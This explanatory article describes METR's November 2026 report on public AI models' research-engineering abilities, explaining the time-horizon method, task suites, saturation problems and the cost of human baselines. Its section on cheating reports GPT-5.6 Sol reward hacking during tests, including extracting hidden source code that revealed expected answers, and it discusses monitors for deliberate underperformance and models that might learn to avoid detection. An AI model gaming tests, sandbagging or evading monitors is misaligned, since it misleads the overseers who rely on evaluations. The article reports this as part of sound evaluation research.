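# METR's November 2026 report on public models' AI research abilities and why they are getting harder to measure

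## What did METR report in November 2026?

METR is a research nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do. On November 20, 2026, it published results from tests meant to find out how much AI R&D public models can already do. AI R&D is the research and engineering companies do to make new AI models, and public models are the ones people outside those companies can use.

Public models are improving quickly at tasks whose results a program can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public model now succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person about 27 hours, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same work.

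METR's results are less clear on tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. METR still rates the newest models higher on this work than the models of a year earlier. But Matt Putz, one of the report's eleven contributors, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

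The report's full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". A test can locate the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails a fair number of its tasks, and METR is running short of tasks that the best models fail. A high score then shows only the minimum a model can do. This is a serious loss for safety evaluators, because governments and the public most want such tests to assure them that a model cannot yet do some dangerous thing.

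### METR, its money and its access

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history it measured AI capabilities. More recently it has also studied whether AI systems might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone would detect and contain those actions.

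Donations pay for nearly all of this. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, provided the first large institutional grant. Later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

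METR has taken no funding from AI companies, and it bars donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts what it calls significant free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its work, and it needs their consent to study models that aren't public.

That consent has been fairly generous. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes broader access for its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development. This access covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and nonpublic information about how the companies use them. An internal model is one that a company keeps for its own staff, either permanently or until release. The November 20 report leaves out internal models, so its figures probably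 understate the capabilities available to the leading companies.

### Why AI research in particular

METR concentrates on AI R&D because a model that can do this work can help make its own successor. If a model takes over part of the coding and experimentation at an AI company, the next model arrives sooner or turns out stronger, and can take over a larger part. The resulting speedup in AI progress is usually called AI R&D acceleration.

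People disagree about how much automating AI research would speed up progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes some economic models that predict it would compress many years of progress into months. AI developers also treat the ability to automate AI research as one to monitor and prepare for. METR worries that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and particularly that events could move too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. Tests of AI R&D abilities are meant to give an earlier warning.

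### The basic terms

METR's results are about agents. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line for running programs, and run in a loop so that it can act, look at the result and act again.

A checkable task is one whose result someone can score quickly and clearly, usually with a program. For example, a bug fix can be checked by running the software's tests. A judgment task can't be scored this way, so experts have to assess the result. AI research includes plenty of both. Training code is largely checkable, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was the right choice.

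The difference matters because much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works well when a program can identify the successes, but it is much harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Gains on checkable tasks therefore may not carry over to judgment tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom MIT Technology Review asked about the report, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and welcomed METR's move toward testing it.

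METR measures how hard a task is by timing skilled people as they do it. Each timed attempt is a human baseline. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. It gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

METR uses these times to express a model's ability as a length of human work, which it calls a time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours because it could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer around that long (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Such a model usually does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. METR also calculates time horizons for an 80% success rate, but a time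 horizon without a stated rate means the 50% one.

### From the first paper to the November report

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when scores on AI tests were rising quickly but it was hard to say what a score meant outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed human working time as a more meaningful unit and reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of that trend became one of the best known in discussions of AI progress.

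Models soon became able to do most of the tasks. On January 29, 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. Even at its release, METR acknowledged that the suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

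METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is consistent with a model barely better than Opus 4.5 or more than ten times as capable by this measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 20 report draws on newer, harder tasks, which METR calls TH2.

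On November 5, two weeks before that report, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of a single company for which METR had access to confidential internal evidence. The work took months, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. News coverage focused on METR's suggestion that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

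Because the evidence was confidential, Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from the text before publication. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it meant.

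The November 20 report requires far less trust of this sort because it covers models that outsiders can use. Another evaluator who doubts METR's figures can test the same models, although an exact repeat would be harder because METR keeps some of its tasks private. Tests of public models can establish what an agent achieves on a task METR gives it. But people want to know how much faster research goes at a company whose staff use such agents, and perhaps better ones, all day, and they still have to infer that. The assessment of Anthropic addressed that question directly, but with evidence that almost nobody outside the two organizations can examine.

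### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The new time horizon of 27 hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it would take a person. It doesn't mean that an agent can work on its own for 27 hours, a reading METR explicitly rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its running estimates. MIT Technology Review has remarked that people often misread METR's original chart, and the new figure could easily be misread in the same way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish 27 hours of human work, a little over three working days, in much less time.

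The hours must also go into a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR has in mind something closer to a long effort to debug a complicated program, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 27-hour figure is based on tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that the agent can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but quite different absolute figures. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of days in programming may have one of minutes in another field.

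Even within software, METR compares AI agents with people who are new to the project. Its instructions contain everything needed for the task, which is fair to both sides but unlike most jobs. An engineer who has spent years on a project knows its history and oddities, and may finish in an afternoon what takes a new hire or freelancer several days. METR's figure refers to the newcomer's time. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone assesses the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The gap between METR's tasks and real work probably widens as tasks get longer. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) pointed out that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, while the tasks in its suite are self-contained.

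According to METR, a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length means something between reliably completing half of them and having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

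## How is a time horizon calculated?

METR introduced its procedure in the March 2025 paper and followed it again for TH1.1. The paper's current version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), gives the details. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an agent attempt each task several times, and checks the attempts for cheating. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon is a point on that curve.

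### The tasks

Each task consists of written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result. The instructions and files have to contain everything a competent outsider needs. Before using a task, METR had at least one person complete it to confirm that it was possible.

The original suite of 170 tasks, now called TH1.0, combined three collections. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take about a minute. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading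 strategies by a factor of 30 by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) supplied seven eight-hour tasks, which are the closest to AI R&D. In one, the worker gets a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside it) are in scrambled order, and has to restore as much of its performance as possible. In another, the worker predicts how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a model larger and training it for longer, using only experiments that each take less than a fiftieth of that amount.

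The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. A typical task is picking which of four files probably contains a password. METR needed tasks this short because GPT-2 and GPT-3, the oldest models on its chart, failed everything longer than a minute. METR wrote all the tasks before seeing how any AI model did on them, so that it couldn't unconsciously choose tasks to suit a trend.

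For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. It also revised the description, the human time or both for 53 others. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

### Timing skilled people

Most of the professionals whom METR times attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who do the software tasks have more experience than those who do the machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other workers. The March 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

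METR wants to time people who would plausibly do such work in their jobs. In *47* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, David Rein, one of the paper's authors, said that timing people picked at random would reveal little because they don't do these tasks in real life.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, worried that timing only people with the right skills hides a kind of difficulty. Someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as most people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR partly intends this. Other tests already measure whether AI can answer questions that few people can, and models do well on them. Those same models used to fail at mundane jobs with many steps, and METR wanted a measure that would show this weakness. Rein described the underlying idea as something like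 the number of actions a task requires, though he called this "mushy" and hard to measure directly.

The tasks do not perfectly separate length from expertise. One of the longest is to find two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Rein said this task depends more on knowing the right attacks than on carrying out a long series of steps.

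When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. It multiplies the times together and takes the root that matches the number of people, such as the cube root for three. If three workers need 2, 4 and 27 hours, the ordinary average is 11 hours, which mostly reflects the slowest worker. The geometric mean is 6 hours, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 27. Some people take many times longer than others, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the models' results better than the ordinary average.

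METR leaves failed attempts out of this calculation. In the March 2025 data, 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so this excludes nearly half of them. But many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI models. Some workers lacked the expertise for a task. Others gave up early, which the pay scheme encouraged because they could earn more on a task that suited them better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, objects to ignoring the failures and to treating the resulting time as exactly known.

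Some tasks got their times in other ways. For 21 of the original HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time, partly from similar tasks and less formal trial runs. On RE-Bench, workers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts each task as eight hours long. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks on a special web page with a more precise timer, because the few seconds lost in METR's usual setup would have badly distorted the time for a two-second task.

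### Why the standard is a newcomer

An experiment in the March 2025 paper supports METR's choice to compare agents with newcomers to a project, such as new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's software projects and compared the staff who maintained it with outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer fixed one of the issues, an error caused by a missing folder, in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81.

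They then ran three AI models from 2024 on the same issues. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. One issue required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The models failed in all 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for one that takes an hour and a half.

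This is a very small sample of work from one project, and the models are old. Still, it gives METR a reason beyond convenience to use newcomers' times, since agents also start without knowing the project. However, contractors often had to learn what the project's tools were, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

### Running the agent and checking for cheating

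To test a new model, METR first connects it to a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. METR tries out scaffolds on a small, separate set of tasks and fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability, because a poor setup can make a capable model look weak. METR says the agent then makes six independent attempts at each task in the main suite, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. In the March 2025 paper, agents made about eight attempts per task.

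Next, METR looks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and staff look for more by hand. Several people review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks that the model had a large enough text budget. The attempts could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks down or tasks turn out to need repair.

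METR counts each attempt as either a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks with a range of possible scores, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. On HCAST, this is the target the human workers had to reach, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

When Kwa and colleagues counted partial credit by using the unconverted scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a time horizon of nearly two hours, about twice the original estimate. They considered this too generous because, on most tasks, averaging half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

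### The curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It summarizes them with this formula:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the task's length in human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is h. The slope, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

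σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Large positive numbers give probabilities near 1, large negative numbers give probabilities near 0, and zero gives one half. When a task's length equals the time horizon h, the two logarithms cancel to zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, which is why h is called the 50% time horizon.

The calculation uses the logarithm of task length because ratios between lengths matter more than differences. An extra hour makes a one-minute task much harder but hardly changes the difficulty of a 29-hour task. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of length adds one, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task and the time horizon. The data roughly fit this approach. Kwa and colleagues found that the models' average success rate fell by a similar amount with each doubling, and that this relationship accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in success.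 Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether difficulty rises so evenly across all lengths.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. METR gives less weight to similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. In a family of n similar tasks, each has a weight of 1/√n. Nine crossword tasks would each have a weight of 1/3, so together they would count as much as three unrelated tasks.

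Exam designers use a similar formula in item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so the result is in hours rather than an abstract score. This also means that one agent's time horizon doesn't depend on how other agents did.

### A worked example

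The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of h = 16 hours and a slope of β = 0.6. Its predicted success rate on a task that takes a person 4 hours follows in three steps:

1. The task is two doublings shorter than the time horizon, because log₂ 16 − log₂ 4 = 4 − 2 = 2.
2. Multiplying by the slope gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
3. The logistic function gives σ(1.2) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·²) ≈ 0.77.

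The agent should therefore succeed about 77% of the time.

The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the logistic function equals 0.8. This happens when the function's input is ln 4, or about 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 1.386 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 doublings, so the 80% time horizon is 2.31 doublings below 16 hours, or 16 / 2²·³¹ ≈ 3.2 hours.

A flatter slope means success depends less on task length. The next table compares the invented agent with another that has the same 50% time horizon but half the slope.

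| Human time for the task | Success rate with β = 0.6 | Success rate with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% | 35% |

The agent with the flatter slope is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. Its 80% time horizon is only about 39 minutes. The two agents have the same 50% time horizon, but anyone who needed dependable results on four-hour tasks would prefer the one with the steeper slope.

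Real agents have had slopes close to the 0.6 in the example. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. In the first version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

Many users would want more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon. For the invented agent with the steeper slope, the formula gives a 99% time horizon of just under five minutes. Checking that figure would take a great many very short tasks. An agent with 99% reliability fails only one attempt in a hundred, so a few tasks that wrongly score successes as failures could ruin the estimate.

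### From time horizons to a doubling time

A doubling time describes a series of models. To calculate it, METR plots each leading model's time horizon against the date the developer announced the model, again using a logarithmic scale for the time horizons. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot. METR finds the line that fits best, and its slope gives the number of doublings per day. Dividing 1 by that number gives the doubling time in days. For example, if the best time horizon rose from 1 hour to 16 hours in 20 months, it doubled four times, or once every five months.

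Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, growing by a factor of about 3.4 each year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would make time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

Kwa and colleagues used bootstrapping to see how much chance could have affected the result. They drew 10,000 random samples from their own task families, tasks and attempts, and repeated the calculation for each sample. The middle 95% of the results ranged from 166 to 240 days.

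They were more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's time horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite may happen to contain unusually hard ones. These would lower every model's time horizon. If they lowered each horizon by the same factor, the line would move down but keep its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 didn't affect all models equally. When METR recalculated the time horizons of 14 models with the new suite, those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from about 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours. Because older models' time horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two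 suites measure slightly different things.

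## Why did METR need new tasks, and how did it build them?

By February 2026, the best models could solve some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1. Lee (2026) estimates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the longest of those tasks takes a human about 30 hours. In one of them, the model must fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip. METR had few harder tasks left for testing the next models.

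### How a ceiling affects a time horizon

Most AI tests have an obvious ceiling. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on subjects from genetics to international law, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be due to chance. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

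A time horizon has no maximum. When a model starts solving the hardest tasks, its estimated time horizon keeps rising, but the data put a weaker and weaker limit on how high the true figure could be. If a model solved every task, the data would set no upper limit, because a longer time horizon would always fit a perfect record slightly better.

METR then has to extend its curve beyond the tasks it has. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an agent succeeds at 77% of 16-hour tasks and that METR has no longer ones. If the curve's slope is 0.6, the formula gives a 50% time horizon of 64 hours, two doublings above 16. If the slope is 0.3, it gives 256 hours, four doublings above 16. METR can roughly estimate the slope from shorter tasks, but it needs longer ones to check whether success keeps falling at the same rate.

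Luck also matters more. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 32-hour time horizon should solve an average of 6.5 out of ten 16-hour tasks. An agent with a 64-hour horizon should solve 7.7, and one with a 128-hour horizon 8.6. Doubling the horizon therefore adds about one solved task in ten, a difference that chance can easily produce.

METR ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

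Becker's figure of 14.5 hours is higher than the 12 hours METR now gives for the model, probably because METR corrected a mistake in March 2026. The mistake concerned regularization, a technique that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). Such technical choices affect estimates more where data are sparse, as they were around the newest models' estimated time horizons.

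METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart. Sixteen hours is only about half the length of the longest tasks in TH1.1. Even estimates below 16 hours could be very uncertain, as the one for Opus 4.6 was.

The ceiling also made the trend hard to see. Opus 4.6 had about twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Cotra saw the result as a sign that she had been too conservative in expecting slower progress, but she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

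### Testing Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, before its release. METR wanted a quick upper limit on what the model could do, so it used 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some focused on R&D.

Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

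These failures were too few to establish an upper limit. METR said it would need more hard tasks, ready for use, to set one by testing alone. It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate R&D for leading projects that last several weeks. It based this conclusion partly on the trend in earlier models' abilities and on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

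The conclusion is reasonable, but it would be more reassuring if the model had clearly failed a test. A model can depart from a trend, and Anthropic had an interest in what METR concluded. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

### How should METR count cheating?

Harder tasks don't help if an agent gets a good score without doing them. METR counts both reward hacking and the use of methods that a task forbids as cheating. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold.

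METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is more than 16 months of progress.

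Each method makes a different assumption about what the agent would have done without cheating. METR usually counts the cheating attempts as failures, which makes the time horizon too low if the agent could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes makes it too high if the agent couldn't. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done about as well on those attempts as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which makes the time horizon too high if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

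Leaving out the attempts also removed all the data on several especially informative long tasks. This is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. As with Mythos 5, its own tests were inconclusive, so it relied on the long-term trend and on evidence from the developer, in this case other test scores supplied by OpenAI. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, and therefore concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI R&D possible.

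OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication and could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR believes that how much a model cheats can also depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task. A change in wording could therefore alter a model's measured time horizon even if its abilities stayed the same.

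Cheating that METR doesn't detect also inflates the result, because it counts as success. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior fairly overt and was somewhat reassured that people had noticed it. It said it could become more worried if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

An agent could also make its measured ability too low by deliberately doing badly. METR said in its progress report for December to February that it had improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Longer tasks will probably make monitoring harder, since each attempt leaves a longer record to search.

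### The shortage of time and experts

Each METR evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, and staff time is limited. When METR listed recent gaps in its public chart, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3. It warned readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR does some of the work before the first task. For a nonpublic model, it has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behavior in the developer's interface. For an open-source model, it has to find a company that can run the model reliably without keeping any data, because some of METR's tasks are private.

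Longer tasks add to the delay. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would need 40 hours for one attempt at a 200-hour task. METR can run many attempts at once, but it may lose days if it discovers a fault late in an attempt.

Finding people to do the tasks is harder still. In April 2026, Lee reported that METR paid programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubted that METR could find enough experienced programmers even at that rate, because many would have to leave their jobs to spend several weeks on a test.

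Lee also raised a problem that money can't solve, which is that goals often change over weeks or months of real work, and people may disagree at the end about whether the work was done well. Organizations have trouble judging their own employees on such projects. The time a person takes on a task is meaningful only if everyone can tell when they have finished, which gets harder as tasks become longer and more open-ended.

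### What METR changed in TH2

TH2 has tasks of up to about 200 hours, nearly seven times as long as the longest in TH1.1. A time horizon of 27 hours falls well inside this range, so METR can look for failures on longer tasks. On TH1.1, a 27-hour horizon would have been far above the 16-hour limit and close to the length of the longest task.

The November update also included more open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reported. Some were judgment tasks, such as designing evaluations, which METR's own researchers scored.

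METR could not time people on most of the new tasks. Kinniment and colleagues obtained formal human baselines for only three, all relatively easy to check. METR looked for suitable experts individually and offered them $200 to $350 an hour, four to seven times the minimum rate Lee had reported in April. For the other tasks, it relied on estimates of how long an expert would need.

Most of the times for TH1.1's longest tasks were already estimates. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the times across the new suite are estimates too. The new suite covers a wider range of difficulty, but METR knows less precisely how difficult each task is.

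The three baselines are a limited test of METR's time estimates. If people take about as long as METR expected on those tasks, that is some evidence that its estimates are sound for similar work. It is weaker evidence for tasks that are harder to check, where an expert may not know when to stop. Errors in the human times mainly affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler found that they affect the doubling time much less.

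### What more baselines would cost

A 200-hour task takes one person five weeks at 40 hours a week. At METR's rates, one such attempt would cost between $40,000 and $70,000. The next table shows the cost of larger numbers of attempts, counting only the experts' hourly pay and not bonuses, recruitment or task design.

| Baselines | Hours of expert work | Cost at $200 an hour | Cost at $350 an hour |
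|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one 200-hour task | 200 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Three attempts at one 200-hour task | 600 | $120,000 | $210,000 |
| Three attempts at each of ten 200-hour tasks | 6,000 | $1.2 million | $2.1 million |

The last row requires more than twice the 2,529 hours of timed attempts used in the March 2025 paper. Those 2,529 hours would cover fewer than 13 attempts at 200-hour tasks.

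METR leaves out failed attempts, so some of the money would produce no usable time. About half of the attempts in the March 2025 data failed. At that rate, each usable time for a 200-hour task would cost an average of $80,000 to $140,000 if the people who failed worked the full 200 hours, and less if they gave up early.

METR could probably afford a program of this size. Even $2.1 million is only about 3% of the $71 million in new commitments it announced in August, although that money must also fund METR's other work. The shortage of suitable people is probably the bigger constraint. AI R&D experts who could complete such tasks usually have demanding jobs, and those free for five weeks may not be typical of the field.

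Part-time work would make experts easier to recruit, but at 10 hours a week, a 200-hour task takes 20 weeks, or about four and a half months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would more than double before the expert finished.

The same rapid progress limits how long TH2 will remain useful. Lee expected tasks of up to 160 hours to extend the life of METR's test by at least a couple of years, but he assumed that time horizons doubled every six or seven months. At the November rate, they would grow from 27 hours to 200 in about 10 months. METR's estimates may lose precision well before then, since TH1.1 became unreliable at about half the length of its longest tasks. If the same happens with TH2, the limit will be around 100 hours, which time horizons would reach less than seven months after passing 27 hours.

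## How fast are models improving on tasks with checkable answers?

Across TH1.1 and TH2, the time horizon of the best public models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Kinniment and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months for the doubling time. Time horizons would grow more than fiftyfold in a year at the fast end of that range and about 5.5-fold at the slow end.

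On the new tasks, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the leading model had a time horizon of about an hour. That is about 4.75 doublings in the 20 months before METR's report, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's estimate but well within its interval. The calculation is cruder than METR's because it uses only two models and counts the time up to the report, although the 27-hour model came out earlier.

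The 27-hour time horizon is for a 50% success rate. If 80% time horizons are still four to six times shorter, the same model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 4.5 to 7 hours.

### Comparing 27 hours with earlier models

The next table compares METR's estimates for some earlier models with the new figure. The last column divides the months between each date and November 2026 by the number of doublings needed to reach 27 hours.

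| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Doublings to 27 hours | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 1 hour | Not shown | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | Up to about 12 hours | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.3 | 4.0 |

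The new figure of 27 hours is more than twice the upper limit for Opus 4.5, so models have clearly improved since late 2025. Improvement over other 2026 models is much less certain, because 27 hours is within the intervals for both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The sharp slowdown after February implied by the row for Opus 4.6 may reflect error in that model's estimated time horizon. If its true time horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time since then would be 3.8 months, close to METR's estimate. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol may be too low, because METR counted cheating attempts as failures, including one where the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

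The earlier models' figures come from TH1.0 or TH1.1, while the 27-hour figure comes from TH2. If TH2's tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, the 27-hour figure understates progress since early 2026. There is some reason to suspect this, because METR found that models did worse on tasks that cost more than others of the same length.

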